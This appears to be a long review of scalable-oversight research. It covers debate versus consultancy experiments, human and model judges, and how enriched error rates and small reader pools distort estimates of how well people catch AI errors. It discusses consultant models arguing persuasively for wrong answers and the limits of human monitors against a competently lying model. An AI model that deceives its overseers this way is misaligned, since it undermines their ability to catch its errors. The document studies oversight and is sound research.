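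Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several parts of the design at once and found the opposite. They hid the story from the judge, who saw only the experts' arguments and the brief quotations the experts chose to reveal. Judges could question the experts and decide when to stop. The experts were again human, many of them from a university debating team, and the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

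When GPT-4 played the expert, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. The experiment with human experts is therefore a better guide to capable models than the one with GPT-4, but only by analogy, since its experts were people.

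Michael and colleagues also asked judges for probabilities, and these results are less encouraging than the accuracies. If *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, then

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores −1, while one who gives the right answer a probability of only 1% scores about −6.6, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The average score was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in debates with GPT-4, and −1.16 in consultancies with GPT-4. In the three conditions other than human debate, judges picked the right answer at least 74% of the time, but the average judge would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

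The comparison between debate and consultancy was also open to confounding. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, and the mix of participants changed over the months. They ran partial checks for this, but they did not assign judging at random.

Debate probably helped here, and not in the earlier experiments, because the judges couldn't see the story. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in later work also weakened when judges could read the passage, which suggests that debaters were partly helping judges find evidence rather than weigh it. The value of bare quotations in the single-turn experiment also supports this. If debate works by revealing hidden text, it may help little in practice when a developer is asked to approve a command and can already see all of it. It may help more when someone oversees changes to millions of lines of code, because that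 person is closer to the position of a judge who can't read the story.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used language models of different strengths as the experts. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

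None of these judges began with strong opinions about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to assess factual claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though mainstream judges benefited more. Mainstream judges whose answers were wrong both before and after gained more confidence from consultancy than from debate.

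The founding human studies differ so much in size and procedure that their accuracy figures can't be compared directly.

| Study | Judges | How often the answer was wrong | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 | One of the two answers on offer | 90 seconds with the story | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 | One of the two answers on offer | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | 72% correct with arguments, 75% without |
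| Saunders and colleagues | 6 per summary, one in each condition | Every misleading summary had a planted flaw | No limit | 45% of planted flaws found with criticisms, 27% without |
| Bowman and colleagues | 10, of whom 8 counted | 43% (exams), 41% (stories) | No timer (exams), 5 minutes (stories) | Exams: 75% with the model, 57% without. Stories: 77% and 49% |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | Half of consultancies | About 1,000 words | 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy |

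### Why copying the model is the right baseline

Someone who copies an AI model's answers scores as well as the model does, so a judge who scores lower after a debate has done much more work for a worse result.

Michael and colleagues could not run into this problem, because their consultant argued for a side chosen at random and a judge who always agreed with it would score 50%. They chose this design to test a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. But an AI assistant ordinarily gives the answer it favours, and its user knows that it is usually correct. Open consultancy reproduces this situation by letting the AI choose which answer to defend. This makes it a harder comparison to beat, because the judge can get most questions right by agreeing with the AI.

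There is also good reason to doubt that people will beat it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on people working with AI. In Recchia and colleagues' summary of the findings, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By that comparison, teams did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Teams outperformed both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

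Scalable oversight is, by definition, aimed at cases where the AI is better than the person, and it asks people to make decisions. Vaccaro's results are unfavorable under both conditions. However, they are averages, and the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. We therefore cannot assume that a team will beat the AI without an experiment that shows it.

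In the sandwiching experiment, participants scored 57% on exam questions by themselves and 75% with the model's help, but they may have improved only because they copied the model whenever they didn't know the answer. A participant who knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest would score about 55% (40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%). If they instead copied a model that was right on 60% of the questions they didn't know, they would score 76% (40% plus 36%). So participants could have made the whole gain on exam questions without detecting a single error in the model's reasoning.

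The direct evidence for this comes from the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues and is suggestive at best. Participants sent fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). The gap was larger in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 against 5.8). If careful cross-examination were producing the correct answers, we might expect the reverse. But hard questions would lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people used.

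On the story questions, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants may actually have been checking the model on these questions. Several described asking it for a quotation and then searching the story for the passage, which is a way to verify an answer without already knowing it. The story half of the experiment is therefore better evidence for oversight than the exam half.

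The gain from combining a person's knowledge with a model's will shrink as models come to know everything the person does, but the gain from checking quotations need not, at least where there is a text to check against.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. Their questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and the grammar and vocabulary of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

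In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first answer, talked to a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly. Participants could not search the web, but they received advice on questioning the model, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

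Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time afterwards. This is a large assistance effect of 16 percentage points, but the model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. The confidence interval for the participants' final score ran from 68% to 74%, so their shortfall was probably not due to chance.

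According to the published counts, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Their overall score of 71% implies that they gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model got right. In reader-study terms, participants caught about 38% of the model's errors and wrongly rejected about 18% of its correct answers.

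So they could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. They did worse than copying because correct answers were three times as common as errors, which gave them many more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch a wrong one. How such results change with the share of wrong answers is a separate problem.

These figures also show that copying is a limited baseline, because it catches no errors. That matters a great deal to someone approving commands, though not on a quiz, where all wrong answers count equally. If missing an error does more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good answer, the participants' judgments in Study 1 were more useful than blind trust, despite their lower accuracy. The best test would report both whether the judge is more accurate than the model and how many errors the judge catches for each good answer they reject.

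Only 40 of the 72 catches reflect skill. In these, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the participant clicked the wrong button, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently mistaken or lied competently.

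Half of the participants in Study 1 also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no reliable benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments did improve accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, though it has some outside support. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weak models as judges, also found that judges were more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy when the overseen model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

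### More research, more confidence

Study 2 addressed the concern that seven minutes without a search engine is a poor test of what people can do. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each of them at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screens. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4, such as terms to look up.

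The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them scored 73% and those who didn't scored 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, the suggestions seemed to do slight harm, but this effect disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for every correct answer and changed the instructions. The quality of the suggestions may partly explain why they didn't help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert.

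More worryingly, participants trusted GPT-4's answer more after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer may contain several true statements, and a participant who confirms one may take it as support for the conclusion.

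Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but a legal question that GPT-4 gets wrong may also mislead people who search the web, whether or not they have seen GPT-4's answer. Separating the two explanations would require many people to research the same questions without seeing the answer first, and only ten did. They scored 73% on average, so seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have added nothing to ordinary research, although ten people are too few to establish this.

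The spread of scores also suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers pulled nearly everyone towards the model's own score of 75%, raising the weakest participants and holding back the strongest. The standard deviation was 12 points among the ten people who worked without AI, but only 4 to 6 points among the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. The best two people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers.

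Recchia and colleagues reported in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The simple protocols they tried are a small sample of what might work, and all their questions had just two possible answers. Still, anyone who proposes a protocol now needs to show that it beats open consultancy.

### Debates with models as judges

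Three studies from 2026 take up the challenge in different ways, but all of them replace the human judge with a language model.

Elasky and colleagues compared open consultancy with debate, which the earlier human studies had not done. In both, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it to a weaker model acting as judge. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

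The researchers measured success with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly, so the measure does not reward copying. Debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, by 14 to 16 points under the main set of instructions. It made no detectable difference in the other two.

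Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a pairing succeeded only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. With only five pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. They also found that further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A single independent criticism produced most of the benefit, which makes debate similar to the written criticisms that Saunders and colleagues had tested on people four years earlier.

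In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that making expert advisers compete is a mistake. In their experiment, two advisers with different answers looked for the point on which they disagreed and could change their minds if persuaded. The judge, again a model, was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% under standard debate.

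It is less clear that this is oversight. If we ignore small errors, their mathematical account of the judge's accuracy comes to

accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end up right) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the correct side of a continuing disagreement. In standard debate neither adviser may switch, so the first term is zero and everything depends on *q*. In the collaborative version, the first term can do most of the work, and the judge earns it by accepting whatever the advisers agree on. The gain may therefore come from two capable models correcting each other while the judge copies the result. That would be useful, but it gives no protection when both advisers share a mistake. Jiang's group also assumes that the advisers are broadly honest.

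In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to make a human judge's decision independent of how persuasive the model is. The judge accepts a claim only after it passes enough small checks, such as comparing randomly chosen entries in a conference schedule with fixed records. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, the researchers can prove a limit on how often the judge will accept one.

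This protocol is vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes because a single failed check means rejection. A reviewer who wrongly fails 1% of sound entries would reject a good schedule about a quarter of the time after 30 checks. The guarantees depend on how reliably people carry out the checks, which the experiments do not measure because a second model played the reviewer. Even with a model as the reviewer, whether accepted answers were more accurate than the rest varied with the task and the pair of models.

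Using models as judges is cheap and allows far larger experiments, but model judges don't get bored or worry about looking foolish as people do. We also don't know whether a tired engineer would check a critic's claims more or less carefully than a small language model does. These studies are therefore evidence about which protocols deserve a human trial, while the evidence on how assistance affects people still comes from the human experiments.

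### Use in practice

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of frontier AI companies using scalable-oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, so some may use debate or written criticisms internally. But if the claim is right, nobody can yet compare workplaces that use these protocols with workplaces that don't, as Fenton and Lehman did for computer-aided detection.

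Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The human experiments mostly tested difficulty, by giving a judge one hard question at a time. A protocol that worked in those experiments could still be inadequate for an engineer who has several hundred changes to approve by the end of the day.

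## Enriched prevalence: what changes when errors are rare

An engineer approving several hundred AI-written changes may find only a few that are wrong. Judges in oversight experiments encounter errors far more often. The consultants that Michael and colleagues studied argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the model in the first sandwiching experiment got about 40% of its questions wrong.

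Researchers enrich test sets so that they need fewer cases. In a screening programme, cancer might appear in 0.5% of images, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. At that rate, researchers would need about 10,000 images to collect 50 cancers. If half the images showed cancer, they would need only 100.

When errors are rare, people need more evidence before they flag one, most of an assistant's warnings are false, and average accuracy depends almost entirely on how people judge correct work.

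### The best threshold depends on prevalence

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, predicts how far a reader's threshold should move. It assumes that each case gives the reader a numerical level of suspicion, and that the reader raises an alarm whenever suspicion exceeds the threshold. For clean cases, suspicion follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For cases that contain an error, it follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher mean, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The larger d′ is, the better the reader can tell errors from clean cases.

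At a suspicion level of *x*, an error is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2) times as likely as a clean case to have produced that level. An alarm is worth raising when this ratio is greater than

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *p* is the prevalence. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

best threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Consider a reader with a d′ of 2.

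| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Errors caught | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 3.65 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row. With 199 clean cases for every error, a reader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let nearly everything through, even though this catches only 5% of errors. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the reader should flag many more cases, but would still catch fewer errors than in the enriched set.

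A reader who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm should flag 83% of the clean cases in the enriched set. Few participants would do this, since a miss in a laboratory harms nobody. The laboratory makes errors more common, which should lead people to flag more cases, but it also removes the harm of a miss, which should lead them to flag fewer. We can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how seriously people take misses at work.

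The same reasoning applies to someone judging an AI's arguments. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Suppose a judge hears an objection that is ten times as likely to come up if the AI's answer is wrong as if it is right. A judge who started at 50% should now be 91% sure that the answer is wrong. An overseer who knows that the AI errs 5% of the time should be only 34% sure, and might reasonably approve the answer. So if the answer is wrong, a person who catches the error in the experiment might approve it at work after hearing the same objection.

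### Do people miss more when targets are rare?

In a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing a search task missed 7% of targets when targets appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have replicated it many times.

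*How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect as mostly a shift in threshold. People also stop searching sooner when they keep finding nothing. Someone who stops reading a code change halfway through has less evidence to judge it by, so their d′ may fall as well.

Raising prevalence has the opposite effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a search task that simulated breast screening. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarm rate nearly tripled to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from other images.

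In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as the theory predicts, but novices were more willing to report one when fractures were rare. The statistical evidence for this difference was modest (*p* = 0.04). If the difference is real, the usual correction for prevalence would move the threshold in the wrong direction in oversight experiments that recruit non-experts.

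The evidence on radiologists is also less simple than the laboratory effect suggests. David Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in a laboratory setting. The AUC does not depend on where readers set their threshold, so this result does not rule out a threshold shift, although it is sometimes taken as reassurance about enriched sets. Gur's group reanalysed the same data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way consistent with such a shift.

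In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

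The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the clean cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so these cancers were visible to people who were expecting cancer.

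This evidence is valuable because the radiologists believed they were judging real patients. But a shift in threshold may not explain the whole difference in miss rates. Under the signal detection model, the reported rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. A reader with the laboratory d′ and the clinic's false-alarm rate would have missed about 17% of the cancers, compared with the 30% missed in the clinic. On these figures, the threshold accounts for only about five of the 18 percentage points between the clinic and laboratory miss rates.

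That calculation is fragile because the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from just 50 readings. If the true rate was 11%, which is compatible with the data, the threshold would explain nearly the whole gap. Otherwise, the radiologists were worse in the clinic at telling cancer from healthy tissue, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly or for some reason unrelated to prevalence.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and laboratory differed in other ways, but they argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder for real patients than for an experiment. They also say that nobody can run the ideal comparison, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

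The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides a second comparison between ordinary screening and an enriched set. It used 758 mammograms from a hospital's screening programme, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, pairs of radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When three study radiologists read the same mammograms without AI, working in pairs and discussing any case that either flagged, they caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

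Nobody had told the study radiologists how common cancer was. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and lowered their threshold without realising it. But different radiologists did the original readings, with patient information that the study withheld. In this comparison, d′ was lower in the laboratory (about 1.3) than in screening (about 2.4), the opposite of the American result. The only finding the studies share is that radiologists raised more alarms in the enriched set.

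The evidence suggests that researchers may not be able to avoid the problem by telling participants to behave as if errors were rare. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which Lau and Huang told participants that targets would appear in either 50% or 10% of cases, which was sometimes untrue. Participants' error rates followed the real prevalence, not the instructions. They may have disbelieved the instructions, and Godwin and colleagues found that expectations do have some influence. However, a study reported by Health Imaging's *Radiology* also found no evidence that expert radiologists read images differently because of the prevalence they expected.

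That study concluded that researchers could therefore design studies for the greatest statistical power. This does not follow if working through a test set changes behaviour where instructions don't. Recchia's participants knew that the model was usually right, but knowing this is different from approving two hundred sound answers in a row.

Feedback may make the problem worse. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes, but the judges could also learn that each side won about half the time. An overseer at work may rarely find out which approvals were mistaken, and will have a very different impression of how often the AI errs.

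### Why a good assistant can produce mostly false warnings

Suppose an assistant flags 90% of an AI system's errors and 10% of its correct outputs. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the assistant produces 450 true warnings and 50 false ones, so 90% of its warnings are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, it produces 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, so only about 8% are right.

Statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value. The assistant is no worse at detecting errors in the second set, but people have much less reason to act on its warnings. Participants in an experiment at 50% prevalence quickly learn that warnings are worth checking, while at 1% they learn that about eleven in twelve are false alarms.

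The problem affects tools already on sale. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* examines how well three programs for spotting AI-generated images work on western blots, images that biologists use as evidence that a protein is present. If one published blot in 200 were fake, only about 1% of the images flagged by the best program would be fake. Even if one in ten were fake, 19% of the flagged images would be.

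The clearest sign that a change in prevalence can reverse an aid's effect comes from a deliberately simple task. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration of an experiment on simulated AI assistance, describes participants judging arrays of coloured shapes as "bad" or "not bad" depending on which colour predominates. A simulated AI acts as a second reader and gives its answer only when it differs from the participant's, and the participant may then change theirs. In earlier experiments in this series, participants did better with the AI than without it when half the cases were bad, but significantly worse with it when 10% were bad.

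The researchers suspected that the low predictive value of the AI's comments was the cause, and they planned to test this with 12 observers at four levels of prevalence. Coloured shapes differ greatly from software or mammograms, and the samples were small. But a task this simple lets researchers vary prevalence while keeping the stimuli and the rule for assistance the same, which Evans and colleagues could not do in a clinic. Testing only at 50% prevalence would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the aid helped.

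Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested warnings with more realistic images. Their 152 participants, who were not medical experts, each looked for simulated cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. Software recommended recalling the woman in 20 of the 30 cases with cancer and 90 of the 270 without. Its recommendations were therefore correct for 67% of images, but only 18% of its recommendations to recall were correct.

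Participants did not always follow the messages. On average, 61% to 68% of the images they recalled contained cancer, depending on how the researchers worded and displayed the messages. But overall they missed more cancers when the software did not recommend recall, and they raised more false alarms when it did. The messages had a large effect on their threshold but no reliable overall effect on d′.

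Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some reliance would have been sensible. Cancer was present in 18% of the images with a recall message and 5% of those without one, so a reader using the formula above should need less evidence to recall a flagged image. The experiment had no condition without software, so it can't show whether the messages led participants to miss more cancers in total than they would have unaided.

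The wording of the message also affected how many cancers participants missed. They missed the fewest when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version in clinics, but they caution that cancer is much rarer there than in their experiment. At 0.5% prevalence, only about 1% of the same software's recall messages would be correct, so a warning as definite as "Cancer Present" might soon lose its advantage.

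### How the average benefit changes sign

Even if people behave in exactly the same way at every prevalence, the average effect of an aid can change. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on outputs that are wrong and lowers it by 2 points on outputs that are right. Then

average benefit = 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*)

where *p* is now the share of outputs that are wrong. If half of them are wrong, the average benefit is +4 points. If 5% are wrong, it is −1.4 points. The two effects cancel out when one output in six is wrong.

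According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an overseer in practice often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, which resembles consultancy. The human experiments in which debate beat consultancy, however, enriched errors by having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This was true of Michael's study and of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

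We can estimate how Michael's result would change if errors were rarer. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Since judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer. Now suppose that an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, that these rates stay the same, and that debate remains 84% accurate whichever side the AI favours.

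| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 50 | 30 | 42 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 950 | 836 | 798 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.6% | 84.0% |

Debate's ten-point accuracy advantage becomes a disadvantage of nearly three points. Debate still catches 12 more errors, but it also rejects 38 more correct answers. It is still the better choice if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. The protocols are equally accurate when about 14% of the AI's answers are wrong.

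A judge who accepted every answer would score 95%, higher than judges scored under either protocol. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants caught 38% of errors and rejected 18% of correct answers, as estimated earlier. At those rates, they would be more accurate than a person who copied the model only if it was wrong on more than about 32% of questions. It was wrong on 25%. If it had been wrong on half the questions, as in the debate experiments, participants with the same rates would have outscored copying by about ten percentage points.

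Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, using language models rather than people as judges. They used nine sets of questions, some about an article that the judge couldn't see and others about mathematics, logic or images. When they assigned the consultant a side at random, debate beat consultancy on every type of task.

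In open consultancy, the model chose the wrong answer on 12% of the questions about hidden articles, 16% of the other text questions and 29% of the questions with images. On the questions about articles, judges were now more accurate with consultancy than with debate. On the rest, debate never did better than consultancy, and matched it only with the strongest judge.

Both analyses drew on the same judgments. For open consultancy, the researchers kept only the existing consultancies in which the model happened to be defending its preferred answer. They reused all the existing debates. Consultancy overtook debate largely because the consultant had been defending a wrong answer in most of the discarded sessions.

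Kenton and colleagues accept that consultancy with an even split is probably a weak baseline. They put more weight on the cases where the model chose wrongly, in which judges did much better with debate. That emphasis seems right if the aim is to avoid rewarding a model's errors during training or to stop harmful outputs, but it is less persuasive if the aim is to get as many correct answers as possible.

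Michael and colleagues asked how judges cope with an unreliable expert, and the even split still suits that question. Estimating the benefit for a user whose AI is usually right requires a different mix of cases.

### When reweighting can repair the estimate

If enrichment changed only the mix of cases, the repair would be simple. Researchers would report the aid's effect separately for wrong outputs and right ones, and anyone could then calculate the average for their own error rate:

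benefit in practice = *p* × (effect on wrong outputs) + (1 − *p*) × (effect on right outputs)

Some results barely need this correction. In the three model pairings where debate helped Elasky's judges, they approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. An aid that does not worsen judgments of correct work helps less on average when errors are rare, but it does not become harmful.

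The calculation assumes that errors in practice are as easy to catch as errors in the experiment, which may not be true. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at spotting wrong answers the model had chosen itself than wrong answers the researchers had assigned to it. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, reweighting an experiment with assigned errors will overstate how many real errors people catch, even with the correct value of *p*.

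The calculation also assumes that people would treat each kind of output the same way at any prevalence, but the evidence on thresholds gives good reason to doubt this. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist made the final decision after either another radiologist or an AI system had read the mammogram. The researchers recalculated their results for a prevalence of 0.6%, but kept the threshold that readers had used in the enriched set. Out of every 1,000 women, the second reader would recall 208 for more tests after an AI reading and 168 after a human one, while radiologists in ordinary screening typically recall only 50 to 100.

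Enriched prevalence can severely distort the estimated effect of AI assistance. When Al-Bazzaz's radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with AI support, they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, and caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. If we reweight these figures to 0.5% prevalence, AI support would prevent about 186 false alarms per 1,000 women. But the radiologists who originally screened these women raised false alarms on only 6 of the 379 healthy ones, or about 16 per 1,000, so AI support could not have prevented 186.

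Most of the apparent benefit seems to come from a mismatch between the AI's threshold and the radiologists'. The researchers had set the AI to flag healthy women about as often as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening. The study radiologists had become much more suspicious than that, and using the AI brought them closer to the usual threshold. This may also explain why they detected fewer cancers with it. In a real screening programme, where radiologists already use a high threshold, the AI might have had little effect, good or bad. Enrichment moved the unaided arm much further from practice than the aided arm, so comparing the two did not cancel out its effect.

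Researchers can correct for a moving threshold if they collect graded ratings. They estimate d′ with and without the aid, then use the formula to predict where readers would put their threshold at the prevalence found in practice. Suppose an aid raises d′ from 2 to 2.5. If half the cases contain errors and misses and false alarms are equally bad, sensitivity rises from 84% to 89%. If 0.5% of cases contain errors and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it rises from 62% to 76%. The enriched experiment would show a gain of about 5 points when the gain in practice would be about 14, so enrichment does not always overstate an aid's benefit.

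Oversight researchers could try this method with existing data, since Michael's and Recchia's groups both asked judges for probabilities. It works only if d′ stays the same when errors become rare. Gur's finding about the AUC supports that assumption. So does Gallas and colleagues' comparison of film and digital mammography, where the difference in AUC changed little as prevalence rose. But neither study combined an AI aid with prevalence as low as in an ordinary workload. People who search less thoroughly, or who have learned to ignore an assistant's warnings, no longer use the same evidence as they did in the laboratory, so their ratings from the enriched set don't show what they would overlook.

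Researchers could test this assumption by running the same protocol with errors in 50%, 10% and 2% of cases and checking whether people's sensitivity and d′ follow the prediction. Michael's and Recchia's experiments each used a single error rate. The lower rates would require many more judgments to observe enough errors, but even comparing 50% with 10% would be informative, since the simulated second reader went from helpful to harmful over that range.

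## Small reader pools: how far a few people can stand for many

Researchers who need more judgments can recruit more people or, usually more easily, give more cases to the people they already have. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, notes that finding enough readers was a challenge for the five mammography studies that re-examined the trial of digital and film images. Only 42 radiologists filled the 100 places in those studies. Extra cases, however, show only how much an aid helps the people in the study.

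### Why more cases cannot replace more readers

If researchers repeated a study with other readers and other cases, they would measure a somewhat different assistance effect. When every reader judges every case with and without the aid, the variance of the measured effect is approximately

variance ≈ V_reader/*R* + V_case/*C* + V_residual/(*R* × *C*)

where *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. V_reader describes how much the true benefit of the aid varies from person to person, and V_case how much it varies from case to case. V_residual covers everything else, such as lapses of attention or a case that happens to confuse one reader. Gallas gives a longer version that separates cases with the disease from cases without it, because a study can have plenty of one and few of the other.

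Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but leaves V_reader/*R* unchanged. If the benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error of the average benefit is 8/√*R* points, ignoring case sampling.

| Readers | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | ±12.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | ±8.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 | ±3.7 |
| 60 | 1.0 | ±2.1 |

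The confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average with sixty readers, but about two and a half with six, because researchers have to estimate the spread between readers from so few people. If six readers gain 5 points on average, the aid could still be useless or harmful for readers in general, no matter how many cases the six have judged.

In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) use data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the wall of the aorta using two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging. They calculate how large a new study would have to be to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. It would need 134 cases with eight readers, 170 with six, and 213 with five. With three readers, the number of cases needed exceeded the program's limit of 2,000.

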